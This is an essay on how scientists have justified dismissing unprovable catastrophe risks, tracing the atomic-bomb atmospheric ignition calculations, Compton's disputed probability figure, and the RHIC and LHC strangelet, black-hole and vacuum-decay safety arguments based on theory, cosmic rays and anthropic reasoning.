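# Epistemic standards for dismissing catastrophes that cannot be disproved

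## What it means to rule out a catastrophe

Epistemic standards are the rules people use to decide how much evidence, and what kind, they need before they believe something or act on it. These rules are hard to apply when a scientist proposes an experiment, someone describes how it might cause a catastrophe, and nobody can prove that it will not. "Catastrophe" here means an outcome that would kill a large share of humanity, or everyone. Physicists faced this problem with the first atomic bombs and again with particle colliders. Virologists, synthetic biologists and AI companies have faced it since. The people involved have usually disagreed about the size of the danger, and often about what it would take to dismiss it.

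*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) says the first such fear to get serious study seems to have been that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and kill everyone. The physicist Edward Teller raised the question in 1942 at a meeting in Berkeley, California, and it remained a concern after the bomb project's work moved to Los Alamos, New Mexico. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, which produces the enormous heat needed for fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Fusion also releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, so if the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released made neighbouring nuclei fuse, the reaction might not stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, was worried enough to travel by train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

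### The ignition calculation

Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, made the first estimate and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). The best-known version of the argument is a classified 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) outlines it clearly.

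A patch of burning air can keep burning and ignite the patch next to it only if fusion adds energy faster than the patch loses it. To estimate the energy gained, the three men used the reaction they considered most dangerous, the collision of two nitrogen nuclei. They assumed it released up to 17.7 million electronvolts, a very large amount for a single pair of nuclei. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so they treated the whole width of the nucleus as a target and corrected for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart.

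To estimate the loss, they traced where the energy from fusion goes. The fragments of each fusion share their energy with other nuclei, and some of it passes to electrons. Fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and the energy escapes because air is transparent to those X-rays. If G(T) is the rate of energy gain at temperature T and L(T) is the rate of loss, the ratio L(T)/G(T) is what they called the "safety factor". When it is above 1, the reaction loses energy faster than it gains it and dies out.

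They found the ratio above 1 at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, puts its lowest value at about 1.6, which they found a bit uncomfortable given how much they were guessing. But the ratio fell that low only at tens of billions of degrees. Yiu (2020) writes in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* that a bomb may briefly reach tens of millions.

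Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way than the one they had modelled. They concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reads that sentence as a sign that the people in charge of the first test, in July 1945, did not know that the atmosphere was safe. The timing undermines part of this reading, since the report came a year after the test and Bethe maintained that wartime calculations had already settled the matter. But Wiescher and Langanke support Häggström's main point, writing that nobody could yet call ignition impossible without measured fusion rates.

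As part of that further work, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. They found a lower rate than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1951 Teller had another group redo the calculation from first principles, with essentially the same result. In 1975 Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* on a computer model with deliberately absurd inputs. It assumed a burst of 375 megatons and nitrogen that fused five times more readily than the size of its nucleus would suggest. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the burst, and Batzel concluded that the catastrophe was "completely impossible".

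### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. As Yiu quotes it, Compton said that he would have stopped the project if calculation had proved that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. Calculation "proved the figures slightly less", and the project continued.

The origin of such a number is unclear. Kent found no probability in the 1946 report, nor any result from which to derive one. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". In Bethe's view, the analysis does not yield a meaningful probability, because there is no plausible way to reach the conditions needed for ignition.

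Compton may not have said it. Kent infers that he did because, as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, is more suspicious, because many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley nevertheless revived the figure in 1975 in an alarmed article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the physicist Max Tegmark has more recently given the name "Compton constant" to the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI.

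Bethe's reply to Dudley was blunt. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been more guarded soon after the war, when, as Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Three decades of measurement and recalculation lie between the two remarks, so the change may be no more than a scientist keeping up with the evidence. (Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was also sick of the question by then.)

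### Four claims that sound alike

Compton and Bethe make different kinds of claims, though they seem to be giving rival answers to the same question. It helps to separate four kinds.

Bethe was entitled to say that the catastrophe was impossible if the theory held. That claim is conditional and contains no number. Choosing premises worse than reality makes it sturdier, because the conclusion then survives considerable error about nitrogen. Konopinski and his colleagues did this, and Batzel's laboratory used even more extreme premises. But pessimistic premises don't protect against a process that nobody thought to include in the model, which was the "distant probability" of 1946. Weapons physicists do get surprised. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected six megatons in 1954 and got fifteen, as the *Bulletin* notes in its reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

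An argument that the risk is below p sets an upper bound, and the true risk may be far lower, or zero. Kent stresses that such bounds typically come from not observing something that a larger risk would have produced, and that we cannot infer the risk's actual value from this. A high bound may therefore reflect thin evidence even if there is no danger. To judge whether a bound is reassuring by itself, Kent proposes supposing that the true risk equals the bound and asking whether one would still go ahead.

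"The risk is about p" is a risk estimate, meaning a best guess at the actual probability. Kent reads Compton's figure this way. An estimate must be based on something, such as a frequency or a probabilistic model, and the ignition calculation had neither. Compton could have meant his own degree of doubt, such as the chance that his colleagues had overlooked something. It would have been reasonable to put a number on that doubt, but calculation could not have "proved" the number.

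Whether a risk is negligible depends on the stakes as well as the probability. A one-in-a-million chance is negligible if the worst outcome is a ruined photographic plate. One common way to account for the stakes is to calculate expected deaths, the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Compton's limit, applied to the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, gives about 7,000. Häggström is wary of basing a verdict on products of tiny probabilities and vast losses, but they make it difficult to call a risk negligible just because its probability looks small. Kent argues that defending a risk as worth taking concedes that it was not negligible. That would apply to a claim that beating Nazi Germany to the bomb was worth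 an expected 7,000 deaths.

Each step from one of these claims to another requires its own premise. Going from "impossible if the theory holds" to "the risk is below p" requires an estimate of how likely it is that the theory fails or that somebody has misapplied it. Going from "the risk is below p" to "negligible" requires a judgment, which physics does not supply, about how much risk is tolerable and for what benefit.

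### Proof and evidence

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises. If burning spreads only where G(T) is greater than L(T), and L(T) is greater at every temperature, then burning does not spread. That step is certain, and no experiment could change it. But the argument also assumes that the formulas for G and L describe real air, that they include every reaction that matters, and that the fire could not travel by some other route. Mathematics cannot settle these assumptions, because a world in which nitrogen fused more easily would be just as consistent as this one. We can only find out which world we live in by measurement. Similarly, Euclid proved from his axioms that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but whether the space between three stars obeys those axioms is a question for astronomers.

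Nobody has ever proved an activity safe in the mathematical sense, and nobody will, even for trivial activities. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and recalls the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. A rule that forbade everything without a proof of safety would forbid crossing streets. When people say that scientists have proved something safe, they can only mean that the premises of the safety argument have enough evidence to support them, and the dispute is then about how much evidence is enough.

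The simplest evidence is a clean record. Suppose that an activity has gone ahead n times without disaster, that the trials are independent of one another, and that each had the same unknown probability p of disaster. The probability of a clean record is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable fluke. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left standing is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it solves

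(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 1,000 it gives 0.003, close to the exact solution of 0.00299. The "95 per cent" describes the method, which yields a bound at or above the true value at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent chance of lying below 0.003. The bound is also compatible with a high risk of future disaster. If p were 0.003, the probability of at least one disaster in another thousand trials would be about 95 per cent.

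The first atomic test was a single trial, and for n = 1 the exact equation gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the chance of igniting the atmosphere, so the world's survival was by itself almost no evidence that the bomb had been safe. Governments have since set off about 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, which lowers the bound to about 0.6 per cent if one treats bombs of very different sizes as repetitions of one trial. Reaching Compton's three in a million this way would take a million explosions. Hardly anyone now worries about igniting the air, and that confidence comes mainly from theory and measurements of the quantities the theory needs, rather than from the record of tests.

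When neither theory nor the record settles the matter but a decision is still due, the burden of proof determines which side loses. Compton's policy, as Buck reported it, put the burden on the people who feared the bomb. The project would stop if calculation proved the chance to be above the limit, and otherwise it would go on. Häggström wants the reverse for AI, with developers having to demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is indecisive, as it usually is in the cases people argue about.

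Scientists, philosophers and regulators have defended six main views of what entitles anyone to set a catastrophe aside, or stands in the way of doing so:

- If well-tested theory leaves no room for the catastrophe, scientists may dismiss it on that ground alone.
- If nature has produced similar events many times without disaster, that record is enough to show that the risk is small.
- Any safety argument may contain a mistake, so nobody should claim a risk much smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong.
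- The more people an error would kill, the stronger the evidence has to be before anyone acts as if the danger were absent.
- A possibility for which nobody can offer a plausible mechanism needs no disproof, however terrible it would be.
- Those who want to do the work must show that it is safe before they begin.

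## The view that well-tested theory is enough

When Bethe called the ignition of the atmosphere impossible, he was relying on theory supported by decades of measurements. Some physicists hold that theory is enough if it has passed its tests in conditions close to those of a proposed experiment and rules out the catastrophe by a wide margin. Perhaps the fullest defence of this position concerns the fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would cause a catastrophe that killed everyone. RHIC, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000.

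### A letter to a magazine

In July 1999, shortly before the RHIC collider was due to start, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that it might create black holes. The magazine also printed a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. In *The Black Hole Case*, a study of how courts might handle such fears, Johnson (2009) recounts that Wilczek did not find the black holes credible, but saw a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of the collider making strangelets, hypothetical small lumps of matter that contain strange quarks. Under certain assumptions, a strangelet could convert ordinary matter into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press still asked about it.

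That same month, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek for a report. They delivered it in September and published a revised version the next year. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000) concluded that well-established physical laws firmly exclude every proposed mechanism for disaster.

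### Energy and gravity

They thought some of the anxiety came from confusing total energy with energy density. A collision between two gold nuclei at RHIC involves about 40 trillion electronvolts, more than any earlier accelerator had put into one collision. A fastball carries about 20 million times as much energy but raises no such concern, because it spreads that energy over something like 10²⁵ atoms. An experiment can trigger exotic new physics only by concentrating energy in a tiny volume.

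A better way to compare machines is by the collision energy of the nuclei's constituents, which are mainly quarks and the gluons that carry the force between them. By this measure, physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, and at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had already studied more energetic collisions than RHIC's. But RHIC would be the first to collide hundreds of quarks at once over a comparatively large volume.

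For black holes, a rough calculation seemed to be enough. If a mass M occupies a region of size R, the strength of its gravity depends on

k = 2GM/(Rc²),

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. At k = 1 even light cannot escape, and the region is a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all the energy of the collision ends up in a space as thin as a nucleus flattened by its own speed, and that nothing resists the collapse. They still got only 10⁻²². A similar figure for quantum effects, based on how readily a collision would emit a single particle of gravity, came to 10⁻³⁴. They thought it pointless to refine either number.

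The classical figure seems to contain an error. The stated rounded inputs, a mass equivalent to 10 trillion electronvolts and a size of 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so the published number overstates the strength of gravity by a factor of tens of billions. This error overstates the danger, but an equally large error that understated it would not have changed the conclusion either, which is the best argument for trusting a calculation with so wide a margin.

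As with the ignition calculation, though, the margin covers only what the model includes, and both figures assume that space has only three dimensions. In 2001, as Johnson recounts, Steven Giddings and other theorists calculated that if space had hidden dimensions, CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make black holes, perhaps one every second. Jaffe and colleagues had called anything close to that "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The new papers were speculative and concerned a much more powerful machine, so they did not overturn the verdict on RHIC. But the general assurance about colliders lasted only about two years, because it rested on an assumption that more careful arithmetic could not have corrected.

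### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

Protons and neutrons consist of two light kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay into lighter ones almost at once. But two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so enormous pressure forces up and down quarks into states of higher and higher energy, until some can lower their energy by turning into strange quarks. This may happen inside neutron stars. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting "strange matter" might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without the pressure. Ordinary nuclei could still survive if he is right, because converting one or a few quarks raises a nucleus's energy, so it would have to convert many at the same moment.

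A strangelet would be dangerous only if it had a negative electric charge, because a positive one would gather electrons around itself and become the nucleus of an unusual atom. A negative strangelet would attract the nearest nucleus, which is positive, and absorb some of it, releasing energy and becoming positive itself. If its most stable form was negative, it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of "no absolute barrier" to this growth. They could think of ways it might stall, such as the released energy blowing the strangelet apart, but they refused to count any of them as evidence that RHIC was safe because they could not calculate them.

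They listed four conditions that must all hold before RHIC could start such a process, and gave reasons for doubting each:

- Strange matter has to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. In simple models of quark matter, gluon forces on average push quarks apart. The matter then holds together only if the "bag constant", which sets the energy cost of confining quarks, is lower than physicists usually assume. Nobody has found stable strange matter anywhere. Stability is "unlikely, but not impossible".
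- A small lump has to last about a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material. Surfaces cost energy, and small lumps have proportionately more surface, which is also why light nuclei are less stable than iron. A lump that could shed protons or neutrons would probably disintegrate at least ten times too soon.
- The stable form has to be negative. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge. But strange quarks are heavier, so a lump should contain fewer of them, and that makes it positive.
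- A collision has to produce one. This is rather like making an ice cube in a furnace, since the collision is far hotter than anything so weakly bound can stand. A negative strangelet is also harder to make than a positive one. With the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1 it needs 22 strange quarks, against 12 for a charge of +4.

Only for production did they have a number with a really large margin. Experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator had shown how readily the debris of a collision clumps together. Each extra proton or neutron makes a clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it roughly another five times rarer. A clump of two forms about once per collision. For a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and a charge of −1, the yield per collision is therefore about

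0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

Physicists expected about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in RHIC's ten-year life, which gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that the whole programme would produce strange matter. This estimate is surely too high, because it assumes that every suitable clump of ordinary particles turns into strange matter.

The same model implies that strangelets were less of a danger at RHIC than at older accelerators, which had already been colliding heavy nuclei for years. At higher energies the debris flies apart faster and clumps less. One proposed mechanism, "strangeness distillation", did favour high energies. In it, a hot ball of quarks evaporates slowly from its surface and leaves the strange quarks behind. But measurements at CERN suggested that these fireballs cool by expanding rapidly, which leaves no time for this process.

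Searches at older machines had found no strangelets, but even the most sensitive could show only that they appeared in fewer than about one in a billion collisions. A rate just under that limit would still have allowed some 200 strangelets at RHIC, so the searches could not rule out strangelet production there.

### Two principles

Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, is well established, but nobody could solve its equations reliably at the density of strange matter, so physicists had to use simple models. Jaffe and colleagues did not trust these models to settle a close question such as whether strange matter is stable. They would trust theoretical arguments that leave "a safety margin of many orders of magnitude". The production estimate has such a margin. If the penalty for each extra proton or neutron were a factor of 5 instead of 50, the estimated yield would rise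 by a factor of 10¹⁸, but the chance of a dangerous strangelet over RHIC's lifetime would still be only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Their other principle limits what an objector may assume. "No limit is possible", they write, "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". For example, the Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. An objector can discount that evidence by supposing that strangelets form only when gold hits gold, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. They were sceptical of all three suppositions, but somebody can always invent others. They also point out that explaining away evidence for safety does not make the danger any more likely.

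It is harder to say who decides which assumptions are poor. Hidden dimensions would have looked like special pleading to many people in 1999, but within two years physicists were writing serious papers about them and the LHC. Jaffe and colleagues judged that theory alone could not give a compelling bound for vacuum decay, in which a violent collision tips empty space into a different state, so they turned to cosmic rays. For strangelets they said that theory was enough, but Kent notes that they stressed this only in the revised version, after he had criticised their use of the cosmic-ray evidence. He allows that the position may be defensible, but it was not the argument Brookhaven had given the public.

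### Whether the arguments could fail together

According to Jaffe and colleagues, a catastrophe would require "several independent, robust theoretical arguments to be wrong simultaneously". Independence matters a great deal here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each of the four conditions has a 1-in-100 chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is

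(1/100)⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now add a 1-in-1,000 chance that physicists have made some shared error about quark matter, and suppose that this error would raise the chance of each condition to 1 in 2. The total becomes

0.999 × (1/100)⁴ + 0.001 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about 6,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared error. Experts who examined the conditions one at a time would hardly notice the difference, because the chance of each rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. More reasons of the same kind would not help much. Two further conditions at 1 in 100 would cut the figure that assumes independence by a factor of 10,000, but would cut the figure that includes the shared error by a factor of only about 4.

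This gives some force to a complaint by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, whom Kent quotes. They wrote in *Nature* that the word "unlikely", "however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough" to calm fears of total disaster. They accepted the reassurance from cosmic rays, but Kent warns that the cosmic-ray bounds also depend on theoretical assumptions about strangelets, so a mistake in the theory might weaken both the theoretical argument and the bounds.

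The conditions are not independent. The arguments about bulk stability, small lumps and electric charge all rely on the same family of simple quark models, several of which Jaffe had helped to develop. If those models are wrong about gluon forces, all three arguments could fail at once. But dependence can also make a disaster less likely. Stronger gluon forces would make strange matter more likely to be negatively charged, because they repel strange quarks less than light ones, but also more likely to fall apart. Similarly, large lumps are more stable but harder to make. Multiplying separate probabilities would miss these conflicts and overstate the danger.

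The production argument is stronger because it draws on heavy-ion data and thermodynamics and depends much less on the quark models. Its estimate of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ stands even if the other three conditions are assumed to hold. The theoretical case is therefore better than a list of four unlikely things, but most of its strength comes from one of them. The estimate also covers only strangelets that form by clumping. Jaffe and colleagues admit that production is so unlikely that they found it hard to model. The chance that they missed some other route must be far larger than 10⁻³⁵, and they don't estimate it.

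### Dragons

In March 2008, when the LHC was about to start and Wagner was now suing to stop it, the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed told Dennis Overbye of *The New York Times* that worries about the death of the Earth or the universe had no merit. He said that quantum physics gives almost anything some probability, and that there is a minuscule probability "the Large Hadron Collider might make dragons that might eat us ...". The blogger jdrouin (2008) copied out the passage in *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator* on the day it appeared.

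The joke reflects how physicists ordinarily treat such numbers. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that a positive strangelet at room temperature would fuse with hydrogen at a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second. Although this rate is not zero, they wrote that positive strangelets pose "no hazard whatsoever". That wording seems reasonable, since quantum theory allows equally absurd possibilities in everyday activities such as making tea, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

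This habit of speech causes trouble when physicists address the public. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that physicists casually call such a probability very small and "not identical to zero", though the event never happens. The blog post *switzerland crash course in new physics* (2010) reproduces the remark. Another post, *rhic alert new yorker* (2007), includes Engelen's account of the remedy, which was that CERN had instructed its officials to say that the chance of the LHC destroying the world was zero. Johnson found a similar shift to stronger wording in CERN's later documents on black holes, from no "risk of any significance" in the underlying paper to the exclusion of "any possibility" in a committee's endorsement of it.

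Dragons are a poor comparison for strangelets. Whether a collision produces a dragon is a matter of chance, and quantum theory itself makes the probability tiny. Whether negative strange matter is stable does not vary between collisions, and the uncertainty is about whether physicists have the right answer. Kent says that the risk from strangelets is "precisely zero" if current theory is correct, but quantum mechanics cannot give the probability that it is correct. Jaffe and colleagues had a figure for fusion with hydrogen but none for the charge of strange matter, and could say only that a negative charge was "extremely unlikely".

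## The view that nature has already run the experiment

When theory can show only that a catastrophe is unlikely, natural events may provide a way to estimate how unlikely. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei and other particles that travel through space at close to the speed of light. They have been hitting one another and other matter for billions of years, some with far more energy than any accelerator can provide. According to the cosmic-ray argument, a collider is safe because similar collisions have long occurred in nature without disaster. The reasoning is like the rule of three, with natural collisions as the trials, and its strength depends on how closely they resemble the collisions in the machine.

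### Vacuum decay

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used the argument in 1983, when RHIC was still a proposal, to study vacuum decay, a change in the state of space that would spread at the speed of light and kill everyone. Since we are here, no collision can have triggered it in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now.

Jaffe and colleagues updated the count. They found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, have taken place in that region. None has triggered the decay, so the chance per collision is unlikely to be much above 10⁻⁴⁷. RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions then give an upper bound of

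2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

But RHIC collides gold. Nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a comparable collision needs two of them, so the number of collisions falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had measured how common such nuclei are at these energies, so Jaffe and colleagues extrapolated from lower energies. The estimate could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude without causing any worry.

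The argument works unusually well for vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum does harm wherever it forms and however fast the colliding nuclei were moving. A strangelet does harm only if it slows down in ordinary matter without breaking up, which makes the comparison with nature much harder.

### The Moon

The Earth's atmosphere consists of light nuclei, which are poor material for making strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked at the Moon, which has no air and has plenty of iron in its soil. Iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 60 billion times a second at or above the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator. That makes about 10²⁸ collisions in five billion years, and they have not turned the Moon into strange matter.

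Most strangelets made this way would fly into the lunar soil at high speed and break up. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that a few would emerge slowly enough to survive, and cut the count by a factor of a million to allow for the rest. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by what remains gives the bound. It varies enormously with how strictly one wants nature to copy the experiment:

| Collisions that count | Number on the Moon | After allowing for break-up | Upper bound on RHIC's risk |
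|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no bound) |

They preferred the first row because they thought iron was a reasonable stand-in for gold and expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. The Moon provides no useful bound for gold hitting gold.

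### A slip in the exponent

The first version of their report, in 1999, gave a weaker bound of about 10⁻⁴ for iron on iron at RHIC's energy and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent found it hard to believe that anyone would say this about a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. In a note he added to his paper in 2015, he guessed at how it had happened.

If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the report's figures imply that cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. When independent events should happen x times on average, the probability that none happens is e⁻ˣ. The Moon's probability of surviving would therefore have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. This seems to be overwhelming evidence of safety, even after any reasonable adjustment.

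But it only excludes near-certain disaster, which nobody had predicted. If the risk at RHIC is some small number r, the expected number of disasters on the Moon is 10,000 × r, and

probability that the Moon survives = e^(−10,000 r).

The Moon's probability of survival depends exponentially on the risk r, so its survival becomes much weaker evidence as r falls. At a risk of 1 in 100, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. At 1 in 1,000, it is about 1 in 22,000. At 1 in 10,000, it is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so the Moon's survival would not be surprising.

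The stated bounds are all set at the level of risk where one disaster would be expected in nature. By the usual 5 per cent convention they should be three times higher, which does not matter for 10⁻³⁶ but is unwelcome for 10⁻⁴. The revised report improved the bound by a factor of ten through better calculations and dropped the remark about comfort.

### Fast strangelets and exploding stars

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, were more worried about speed. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a collision can leave its products almost at rest. When a cosmic ray of equivalent energy hits the Moon, the centre of the collision moves at about 99.995 per cent of the speed of light. A strangelet should be about as fragile as a nucleus, with a fair chance of surviving an impact only below a tenth of the speed of light. If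 strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, those made at RHIC would survive but those made on the Moon would not. Most physicists expected strangelets to form among the fast fragments instead, but Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that would hold even in the worst case.

They found one in collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Occasionally two heavy nuclei of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on, as they do at RHIC, and anything they make is slow. Let p be the probability that one such collision makes a slow strangelet. The argument then runs as follows:

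- Ten billion years of these encounters leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy like ours.
- A star like the Sun gathers its gas from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it should contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
- A galaxy with 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them to strangelets each year.
- Each loss would probably look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. That requires p to be below about 10⁻¹⁹.

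For RHIC's ten-year programme this gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If strangelets consume stars slowly, without an explosion, the extra starlight still gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this does not follow, because if the risk were as high as their bound allows, the chance of at least one disaster in that time would be 63 per cent. The bound also weakens rapidly with energy. For heavy nuclei at the LHC it is about 53,000 times weaker, which would limit the risk only to roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years, and Dar and colleagues themselves advised finding something better.

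### How to escape both bounds

The supernova argument also has a loophole. A strangelet made in space has to survive the millions of years it takes to end up in a star. One that lived for a second would decay harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have ample time to stop and start absorbing matter. The Moon argument does not have this problem, because a strangelet made on the Moon is already surrounded by matter. A determined sceptic can therefore reject both arguments by assuming that strangelets form only at rest, which undermines the Moon argument, and that they are short-lived, which undermines the supernova argument. Jaffe and colleagues considered this combination highly contrived, but admitted that it leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

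In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent played devil's advocate and looked for more loopholes. He noted that the Moon bounds fail, even without any odd assumption about speed, if gold makes strangelets much more readily than iron does. He also suggested that strangelets in space, which meet mostly hydrogen, might absorb it and turn into something harmless, or that the recoil from their decays might speed them up until they broke apart. He did not think any of this was likely, but he argued that nobody can be more confident in a bound than in the assumptions used to derive it, so a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ means little if there is a 1 per cent chance that iron is a bad substitute for gold.

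Some of these assumptions are now better supported. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reports that the same simple model describes the particles produced in copper and gold collisions, and that their speeds are spread at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. This makes the idea that strangelets form only at rest look even more contrived. The evidence is indirect, because the measurements are of ordinary particles and nobody has seen a strangelet.

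### Survivors as witnesses

All these arguments start from the fact that something still exists. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that our own existence is worthless as evidence here, because observers can only find themselves in places that have so far escaped destruction. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone who asked about it would be living in a region that had escaped by luck. This undermines the bound that Hut and Rees derived, which rests entirely on our existence.

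For strangelets and black holes, the remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into either in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, and have found many stars more than ten billion years old. (The Moon is a doubtful witness by this standard. Dar and colleagues expected the conversion to release several million electronvolts per proton or neutron, and a Moon that went up quickly would have taken life on Earth with it.)

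No such witnesses exist for vacuum decay, because the first sign of it is one's own destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth instead. If the decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, the fraction that survives to time t after the Big Bang is

e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the average survival time. When τ is short, few regions last long, so nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom compared this with an estimate of when habitable planets form, and found that so late a date would have a probability below 1 in 1,000 if τ were less than 1.1 billion years. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once per billion years. They then assumed that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which gave an upper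 bound of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

Kent rejected both steps in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a reply to the shorter version in *Nature*. An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only once it exists. At a constant rate of destruction, a planet that forms late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that forms early, so we cannot infer the rate from when the Earth formed. The reasoning works only for something that would also have wiped out the region before the planet formed. Vacuum decay would do that, and the longer version of the paper, which acknowledges Kent for spotting loopholes, relies on the Earth's age only for that case.

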